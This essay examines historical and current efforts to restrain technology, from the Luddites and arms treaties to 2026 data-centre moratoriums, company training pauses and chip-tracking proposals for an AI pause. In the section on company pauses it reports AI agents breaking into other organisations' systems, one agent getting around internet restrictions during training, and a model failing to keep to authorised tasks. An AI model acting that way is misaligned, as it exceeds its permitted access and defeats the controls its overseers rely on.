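The Luddite movement began in Nottinghamshire among knitters who made stockings on frames, machines their trade had used for about two hundred years. The historian Griffin explains in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that they objected to low pay, untrained workers and the shoddy goods that employers made on wider frames. Early in 1811 they removed wires that the frames needed and left them in churches as leverage against the employers. When that failed, they broke about 60 frames in one night. In November they raided a hosier's house and destroyed his wide frames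 but left the ordinary ones alone.

In *The machine breakers*, Eric Hobsbawm (1952) called this "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike fund, so breaking the equipment was the surest way to stop production. The method often worked when an employer could grant what the workers wanted. Miners in Northumberland, for example, won a sizeable wage rise in the 1740s after burning machinery at the pits. Opponents of superintelligence are asking for much more, because an employer can pay higher wages and stay in business, but an AI company that stopped developing better models would expect to lose its customers to a rival.

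The Luddites in Yorkshire did want to get rid of a machine. Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, were losing work to the shearing frame. In the spring of 1812 they attacked many workshops around Leeds, and frightened owners disabled some frames themselves. Within a fortnight, few frames outside the largest mills still worked. The large mills were harder to attack. Two Luddites died in a gunfight with the defenders of Rawfolds mill, and others then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

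The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in Portugal in 1808. Parliament raised the maximum penalty for breaking frames from 14 years' transportation to death, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The machine-breaking did not save the croppers' trade. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson cites contemporary figures showing that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then more than a third of the county's croppers had no work.

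Attacks on cotton machinery had just as little effect. In April 1826, crowds in Lancashire broke about 1,000 power looms in three days. According to Edward Baines's 1835 history of the cotton industry, Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and 55,000 in 1829. If their number grew steadily, the crowds destroyed about 3% of them, and new looms made up for the loss in a little over two months.

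Some earlier campaigns had delayed new machines for longer. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny, which spun several threads at once, out of general use there until the late 1780s. In Wiltshire in 1802, cloth workers burned mills and hayricks, and most employers then waited several years before using the new finishing machines.

But the same machines were spreading in other counties. Hobsbawm repeats a belief that fear of the Norwich weavers kept machinery out of the city. By 1816 East Anglia, the region around Norwich, had lost most of its cloth work to competition from Yorkshire, where employers used more machines. If the weavers did keep the machines out, they may have contributed to that loss.

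### The Swing riots

The best evidence that machine breaking can work comes from the Swing riots of 1830, when farm labourers across southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from the stalks and husks. Labourers had previously done this work by hand, earning up to half of their winter income from it. With a horse-driven machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much.

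*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties during England's Swing riots of the early 1830s. In the second half of 1830 alone, crowds attacked 514 threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes known to have these machines and in 13.6% of the others.

Caprettini and Voth used soil type to test whether threshing machines caused the riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew mainly on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soils had more threshing machines and more riots in 1830, but they had not been more violent before the machines spread. This is good evidence that the machines were an important cause.

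The government put down the riots with troops. Special courts passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only 19. The labourers soon lost the higher wages they had won, but Hobsbawm found that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". He and George Rudé reached the same conclusion in *Captain Swing* (1969), the standard history of the riots.

Other evidence for a lasting effect is thin. An early version of Caprettini and Voth's research, a 2017 working paper, reported that areas with riots lagged for decades in adopting new technology and in the number of patents, but their published article does not make this claim. The machines are also hard to count. Caprettini and Voth relied mostly on newspaper advertisements, and of the 320 parishes where crowds attacked threshing machines, only 36 had any advertisement that mentioned one. Threshing machines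 eventually came back. Portable steam engines made them much cheaper to run from the 1840s, and by the end of the century hardly anyone in England threshed by hand.

If the riots did delay the adoption of threshing machines, it was partly because farmers had little to gain from them. Labour was cheap in winter, so a machine saved little money. Farmers also paid a local tax to support the unemployed, so a farmer who dismissed his threshers could end up paying for them anyway. The radical journalist William Cobbett wrote after the riots that the machines were "by no means a profitable concern". Import duties on grain also meant that farmers who kept threshing by hand faced less foreign competition.

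Some farmers left their machines outside for the crowds to break. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, reminded them that the law protected machines like any other property. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can tell how far the labourers' success depended on the employers' own dislike of the machines.

The labourers probably also destroyed most of the machines in the districts where they rose up. Farmers could still have replaced the machines within a year or two if they had wanted them as much as technology companies want AI chips.

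### Attacks on computers

Between the late 1960s and the 1980s, protesters and armed groups in North America and Europe attacked computer centres. Most of them objected to what the owners were doing, not to computing itself. In February 1969, students in Montreal occupied the computer centre of Sir George Williams University to protest against the university's handling of complaints of racism. The occupation ended in a fire and about C$2 million in damage.

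In August 1970 opponents of the Vietnam War bombed a building at the University of Wisconsin that housed a mathematics centre funded by the US Army. The bomb killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had nothing to do with the army's research. It wrecked much of the physics department but did little damage to the mathematics centre, which stayed open.

A French group called CLODO opposed computing, which it saw as a tool of surveillance and control. It attacked the offices of several computer companies around Toulouse between 1980 and 1983, and the police never identified its members. In the same years the French state began giving telephone subscribers free Minitel terminals, which connected them to online services, and within a decade several million terminals were in use.

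The attacks had no visible effect on the progress of computing. The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every two years, from about 2,300 on its first in 1971 to 275,000 on the 80386 in 1985. The attackers damaged a few sites while manufacturers were selling computers by the thousand, and later by the million. By the mid-1980s computers had spread from central machine rooms into homes and offices.

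### The idea of giving up a technology

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, called for the destruction of every machine. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he argued that machines were evolving much faster than living things ever had, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. If readers replied that destroying every machine was impossible, he wrote, this only proved that they were already servants.

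Butler was at least half joking, and two years later he argued the opposite. But in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a remote country that had made such a decision. Its people destroyed all machinery less than 271 years old, a cutoff they chose after years of argument over a machine for pressing laundry. The civil war over machinery killed half the population.

The modern debate began with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an April 2000 article in *Wired* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of very small structures) because their products might be able to copy themselves. He feared that a small group with the right knowledge could use these technologies to cause destruction on a scale similar to that of nuclear weapons, without the rare materials and large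 factories that nuclear weapons need.

Bill Joy shared a worry with Ted Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski had written that people would come to depend on machines until they could no longer switch them off. Joy read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and could not dismiss it, although one of the bombs had badly injured a friend of his. He called the attacks criminally insane, and he had to show that someone could share Kaczynski's worry and look for a lawful answer to it.

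Joy proposed relinquishment, by which he meant that societies should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do so. He accepted that checking on private companies would be much harder than checking on armies. He hoped that scientists would refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who did it.

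Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), arguing that technology advances through thousands of small steps, nearly all of them useful and harmless on their own. To stop the dangerous results, he argued, a government would have to stop almost everything, and only a totalitarian state could do that. He expected the forbidden work to continue in secret among the least responsible people, while everyone else lost the research that might have protected them. He did accept narrow limits, and endorsed a proposed rule against building tiny machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

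How far Kurzweil's objection applies to AI depends on how much hardware a dangerous system needs. As long as frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, a government can restrict it by watching a few companies and large sites, which does not require a totalitarian state. The objection would be much stronger if better methods ever let someone do the same work on a home computer, because a ban would then require watching private computers.

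### Five attempts at restraint

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying drug-resistance genes or DNA from tumour-causing viruses might escape from a laboratory. No violation has come to light, although nobody inspected the laboratories. Only a small number of researchers could do the work, they mostly knew each other, and public agencies paid for nearly all of it.

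The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the experiments with safety measures that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. It began to relax them three years later, after the feared accidents had not happened.

In 1977, a San Francisco laboratory racing others to isolate the gene for insulin, a valuable drug, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The scientists of 1974 had given up several months of research, but they had no customers to lose or investors to satisfy, so their example is a poor guide to how an industry would behave.

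**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and nearly every country has since joined. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

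The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments for the Biological Weapons Convention, and it violated the treaty from the beginning. It expanded its weapons programme in the early 1970s through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected that the programme existed but learned its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

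So a very large violation continued for nearly twenty years. It was easy to hide because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons. The treaty still helped to make biological weapons disreputable, and most of its members appear to have obeyed it. Many probably would not have wanted the weapons anyway, since they are hard to control and of little use to a state with nuclear weapons.

**Nuclear weapons.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to work towards disarmament, and the other members promised never to get any. In return they could receive help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from declared sites to weapons.

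In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until it lost the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty.

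The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was one of several things that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs, and it pressured others, including South Korea and Taiwan, not to build them. The material for a bomb is also scarce and hard to make.

The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that were already ahead. The world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from just under 40,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. An AI treaty modelled on this one would let the United States and China keep developing frontier models while other countries promised not to. That might reduce the number of countries that could build superintelligence, but it wouldn't prevent the United States or China from building it.

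**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country has since joined. Members report how much of the controlled chemicals they produce and use, and may not trade them with non-members. A fund pays for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

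A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont of the United States, opposed regulation for years before changing its position in 1986. By then it expected to sell substitutes, and CFCs made up only a few per cent of its sales. The main producers could therefore comply with the Montreal Protocol by replacing a product, without leaving the business.

Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although officially reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. This is probably the best example of a treaty surviving a serious violation. Still, it took about six years to discover the cheating, even with instruments that sample air around the world.

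**Editing human embryos.** No worldwide treaty forbids changes to human DNA that children would inherit. A 1997 European convention forbids them, but only about thirty countries have ratified it. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none expressly allowed it. Enforcement depends on national law and on the hospitals and ethics committees that supervise fertility treatment.

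In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He had used a forged ethics approval, and outsiders learned of the experiment only around the time he announced it. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in March 2019 Berg and other prominent scientists called for a formal moratorium. That December a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other researcher has publicly claimed to have done the same, but commercial interest is growing. In 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

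### Is restraint unusual?

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people greatly exaggerate how hard it is to hold back a technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns appear to have slowed, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. She finds embryo editing especially telling because hardly anyone pursues it, even though it might give a country an advantage and countries have no agreement to avoid it.

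Grace also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. If the development of such a valuable drug could be delayed eleven years without any opposition, deliberate opposition to a technology might cause long delays.

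In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that many had thought inevitable. He has collected about 160 possible cases, and says that many still need a closer look.

A technology may fail for reasons unrelated to restraint. Nuclear power was expensive as well as frightening, and electric cars had to wait for better batteries. A case counts as restraint only if there is evidence that somebody could have built the technology and had a good reason to. Restraint can also be undercounted, because technologies that nobody built are easier to forget than those that arrived despite opposition. Maas's collection is useful evidence that technologies aren't inevitable, but it can't yet show how often attempts at restraint succeed.

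AI is also harder to stop than most of the technologies on Grace's list. Penicillin was delayed partly because few people saw what it could do, whereas companies are already spending vast sums on AI chips and data centres. Grace replies that if a superintelligence would probably destroy the people who built it, they have no economic incentive to build it. That is true only if they believe it will destroy them, and the leading companies think they can build it safely or that someone worse will build it first.

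### Why some limits held

The five attempts differed in several ways that seem to have affected their results. The table compares them on these points with a possible limit on frontier AI. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Few suppliers? | Substitutes? | Violations easy to see? | Shared fear? | Weak demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes, few laboratories | Other research | Within a small community | Yes, among researchers | Yes, at first |
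| Biological weapons | No | Nuclear weapons, for some states | No | Partly | In most countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for the material | Protection by an ally | Partly | Yes | In most countries |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a delay | Yes | No |
| Edited embryos | No | Embryo screening | Not until birth or later | Mostly moral disapproval | So far |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for chips | Existing models, for many uses | Large sites yes, new methods no | Disputed | No |

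Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since several of the conditions tend to occur together. But some comparisons are informative. Fear of biological weapons did not make the Soviet Union obey a treaty that nobody could check. Governments wanted nuclear weapons at least as much, yet far fewer countries obtained them than Kennedy feared, and the scarcity of fissile material is an obvious reason.

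Of the five, only CFCs were already a large business when the limit began, so they are the closest match to AI in that respect. The protocol succeeded because producers had something else to sell. A pause on AI could partly copy this, since companies could still sell their existing models. But investors have put in money expecting future models to do a large share of the world's work, and no other product offers them the same return.

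It may be easier to change how widely people fear a technology than how much they want it. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole helped turn a disputed theory about CFCs into an urgent problem within two years, and governments acted before scientists had fully explained the ozone loss. AI has produced alarming incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but experts still disagree about whether they are early signs of a catastrophe or ordinary security failures.

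## Can a local ban, or a pause by one company or country, work?

Lawful measures that cover only part of the world have so far delayed AI very little. American local governments have adopted more than 300 pauses on building data centres, yet construction continues at close to a record pace. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, mostly for a few weeks. A pause by the whole United States would delay AI more, because most AI hardware and the leading developers are there. The length of the delay would depend on how fast China could advance without American models to learn from.

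### The spread of local limits

In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to ban new data centres, at first for a year. Three counties in Indiana also suspended building that year, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Local governments adopted eight moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026, according to Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026).

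Most of these pauses last from a few months to a year and give officials time to write rules on water, electricity, noise and land use. *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (Farmington Voice, 2026) lists three permanent bans, in St. Charles, in Marshall County, Indiana, and in Monterey Park, California. In Monterey Park, 88% of voters approved the ban, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (McGuireWoods, 2026). By 4 November 2026, voters across the country had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured tighter control in 46 of them, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

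States have moved more slowly. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, reports in *Q1 2026* (2026) that legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums early in 2026, and that Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. In July, New York became the first state to impose one. Its legislature had passed a broad bill that included a one-year pause on permits for sites that draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower executive order instead, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026).

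In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the state's electricity grid, and Texas halted new connections until the audit was complete. Davis and Olson report that this is adding months to projects. The state's environmental regulator has also paused permits, probably until mid-December.

### Did construction slow down?

Data Center Watch estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025. It counted another 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). These totals make the opposition look more effective than it is, because they combine abandoned projects with projects that will open late.

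SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centres, checked each affected project. Places with moratoriums had about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity (the largest AI data centre draws about one). Only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027, so the delayed projects equal about 22 days of new capacity at that rate. The audit left out the Texas permit pause, which could add a good deal to the total.

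Most of the pauses don't cover the sites, permits or dates that matter to developers. Boise, Idaho, adopted one in November when it had no applications for large data centres. Pima County, Arizona, exempted the two projects that residents had complained about because they were already under way (TechRadar, *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over*, 2026). The bans are also mostly in metropolitan areas, while about two thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, 2026).

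Satellite images show a brief slowdown in data center construction. Developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September 2026, down 28% from the previous quarter but up 55% from a year earlier, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). October was the second-biggest month on record, at 4.6 gigawatts. Three very large buildings accounted for 1.6 gigawatts of that. If their builders had started a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been only 14%, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence of the trend.

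Government statistics also show that US spending on data-centre buildings reached an annual rate of $85 billion in August, up 73% in a year (Tom's Hardware, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). That figure leaves out the chips and other equipment inside.

Many datacenter projects are late for reasons unrelated to local opposition. Goldman Sachs expects developers to finish only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 on time, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. In the spring, news outlets claimed that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute that claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* and trace it to a Bloomberg article about shortages of Chinese electrical parts.

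### Why refused projects move

When a town refuses a data centre, the developer can build somewhere else, because it still has its money, its customers and its order for chips. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that two North Carolina legislators made this argument against moratoriums in their state, warning that the projects would go to Virginia or overseas. In June, Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre just across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior's rule doesn't apply.

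A developer blocked in one place can easily build in another, because AI companies are short of chips and electricity, while the United States has plenty of places to put a large building. Goreham (2026), in *Data Centers Are Controversial, But It's Not Stopping Construction*, mentions the sites of closed coal plants and factories, and says that builders of large data centres now typically put up their own power plants, which lets them use places with weak grid connections. Moving can still delay a project, because a developer that gives up a site may lose its place in the queue for electricity and have to repeat months of planning.

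The Texas order is harder to avoid than a zoning rule because it restricts electricity. A developer refused by one Texas county can try the next, but both counties may depend on the same grid. To avoid the order, the developer has to generate its own power or build in another state.

Statewide pauses may soon cover much more of the industry. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised one. These states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity. If all nine stopped every planned project, no project moved, and other states built exactly what they had planned, additions to American compute would be 41% lower than expected. With a doubling time of nine months, the American stock of chips would eventually run about seven months behind schedule, by the same calculation as for a partial loss of chip production. If three quarters of the blocked capacity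 moved to other states, the lag would be about six weeks.

### What the limits have achieved

These limits have helped residents more than they have helped opponents of superintelligence. At least 28 cities and counties have adopted permanent rules for data centres, and St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits from one developer. Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey have passed laws to protect households from higher electricity bills. Pennsylvania now requires data centres to pay for their own energy infrastructure and to get local consent before the state issues permits. According to Goreham, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have also stopped asking local governments to sign non-disclosure agreements.

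Local limits also raise the industry's costs. Companies now have to follow hundreds of different rules and lobby hundreds of local governments, as E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* points out. Banks look more closely at local support before they lend, because they don't want to spend months on a project that a council then rejects. Local opposition, permits and electricity supply have all held up a $165 billion project in New Mexico, and Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the cost of delays. If enough lenders withdrew, total investment might fall, and developers would then be unable to build a refused project elsewhere. Construction figures show no sign of this yet.

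The better argument for local refusals is that they can build political support for state and national laws. Opposition groups were active in 49 states by March 2026, and they draw support from both parties. Councillors who vote for a pause may later become state legislators, and governors notice which side wins the votes. New York went from local complaints to a statewide order in this way, and a national law would be the next step.

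Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders partly agree in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). They want the opposition to grow into a campaign for wider regulation of AI companies. But they find that local campaigns mostly defeat speculative proposals, many of which would have failed anyway, while well-funded developers prevail. In Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, officials voted against a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and won a settlement that let them build. Schneier and Sanders suspect that AI companies would rather argue about buildings than about how people use their products.

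The coalition may also be weaker than its size suggests. Most residents object to higher bills, water use and noise. A company can satisfy them by paying for its own electricity and building a quiet data center far from houses, and then train any model it likes there. That compromise would not satisfy people who fear superintelligence, so the two groups could split just as the local campaigns succeed.

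### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. The bill would immediately stop the construction of new AI data centres and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passed a law to make AI safe, protect workers, and prevent harm to communities and the environment. That law would have to expressly end the moratorium, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

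A national law would stop developers from playing states against each other, but they could still build abroad. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would therefore also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections, a provision Yudkowsky had asked for. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race.

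The export clause addresses part of the displacement problem because American companies design nearly all of the leading AI chips. Without it, chips that couldn't be installed in the United States would quickly be sold abroad. The clause would let Nvidia sell only to countries that had passed their own rules, which would give governments that wanted chips a reason to pass them. Few countries would qualify at first, since the bill also requires protections for workers and the environment, so American allies would lose access along with China.

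The clause leaves some gaps. More than a quarter of the world's AI compute is already outside the United States, and American companies could rent it. Huawei could sell its chips to anyone, though it makes very few compared with Nvidia. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the ban would work only if the United States applied it to goods made abroad, as it already does with some of its controls on China.

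The bill would not pause training. Developers could still use every chip already installed, and their methods would keep improving. The moratorium would mainly slow the growth of hardware, so it would slow AI more each year it lasted.

The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to AP's report in Fortune (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Neither chamber has passed it, and if it isn't enacted before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

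A weak federal law could leave opponents worse off if it overrode stricter local rules. For this reason, the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends a clause letting states and towns keep their own limits.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. They did this to give themselves time to fix their own security, not to stop AI.

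After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models that were close to release. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after that run started, the company began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

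A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said within days that it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to AP, it promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

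Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Other companies kept releasing models. In August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, xAI released Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. On Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Index*, which combines many tests into one score, Opus 5.5 reached 58 in late September, while Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. The releases show that no other company stopped when OpenAI did, but they don't show how far the pauses set OpenAI back,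 because the companies had done much of the training beforehand.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

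This is the displacement argument applied to companies. It is convenient for any company that wants to continue, but it is also largely correct about overall AI progress, because a company that stops delays the most advanced AI only by the length of its lead over its rivals. In early 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would support slowing down if others did the same.

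### A pause by one country

A national pause would bind all of a country's developers, so none of them would fall behind a domestic rival. Most countries could pause without affecting frontier AI development, but the United States could not.

The time gained by an American pause would depend mainly on China. Suppose that, without a pause, American developers would build superintelligence in four years and Chinese developers would build it seven months later. Seven months is the average gap Epoch AI found between the two countries' best models. If the Americans stopped for good and the Chinese kept up the same pace, superintelligence would be delayed by seven months. If Chinese progress fell to half that pace, China would need nine years and two months, and the delay would be a little over five years.

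Chinese developers would probably slow down at some point, because they have far fewer chips and would have no newer American models to study. But they could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up, so much of the slowdown might come only after the American lead was gone. The lead would last seven months if Chinese developers kept their current pace, and 14 months if they progressed at half that pace. The researcher Gan similarly estimates that a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

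A short pause therefore looks more defensible than a long one. The United States could stop for several months, use the time for safety research and resume before anyone overtook it. But it would give up much of its lead, which it might need later if a model turned out to be dangerous. A strict ban on chip exports would make the lead last longer, and only the United States could slow its rivals this way.

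Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that a country already under cyberattack can't risk letting others overtake its leading companies. A pause on training would leave existing models in use, so American defenders would keep their current tools, but they would face attackers whose tools kept improving. Companies might also move researchers abroad, which an export ban on chips would not prevent.

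The United States gave up a dangerous technology alone in 1969, when it ended its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union went on to expand its own programme, but the United States lost little because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nuclear weapons might not offer the same protection if China built superintelligence during an American pause.

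## How would an international pause control the hardware?

An international pause would control AI hardware by making owners declare their chips, tracking every new chip from the factory to a registered site, and checking what the owners do with them. MIRI's draft agreement, one of the most detailed plans, would also restrict some AI research, because better methods would otherwise let developers train dangerous models on fewer and fewer chips. A newer plan would stop the production of chips that can train models. Little of this is law today. The European Union and California have rules for very large training runs, but they don't forbid any.

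### Why chips are easier to regulate than ideas

The usual argument for regulating AI through its chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. They found four properties that make compute easier for governments to control than the other inputs to AI.

- Governments can detect it, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
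- They can withhold it, because nobody can copy a chip.
- They can count it, both in chips and in operations.
- Very few firms make the chips, so a government has few firms to regulate.

Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power.

The small number of suppliers has changed least since then. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. They expect the supply chain to stay concentrated for some years, and they think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. The most advanced lithography machines would be hard to smuggle, since one fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an article in Mint. Some inference chips depend less on these machines. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* gives the example of Groq, an American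 designer that used a much older manufacturing process.

Governments can still detect large sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about ten megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, but a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container.

Withholding chips works well only before delivery. After that, a buyer can resell a chip, rent it out or move it abroad, and smugglers have weakened American export controls in this way.

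Chips are fairly easy to count. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But as methods improve, a count of operations becomes a poorer guide each year to what a model can do, so any limit on compute has to keep falling.

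### Finding the chips that already exist

The United States and China would lead the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. Both would sit on an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would do the daily work. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where possible. Countries would update it at least every 90 days.

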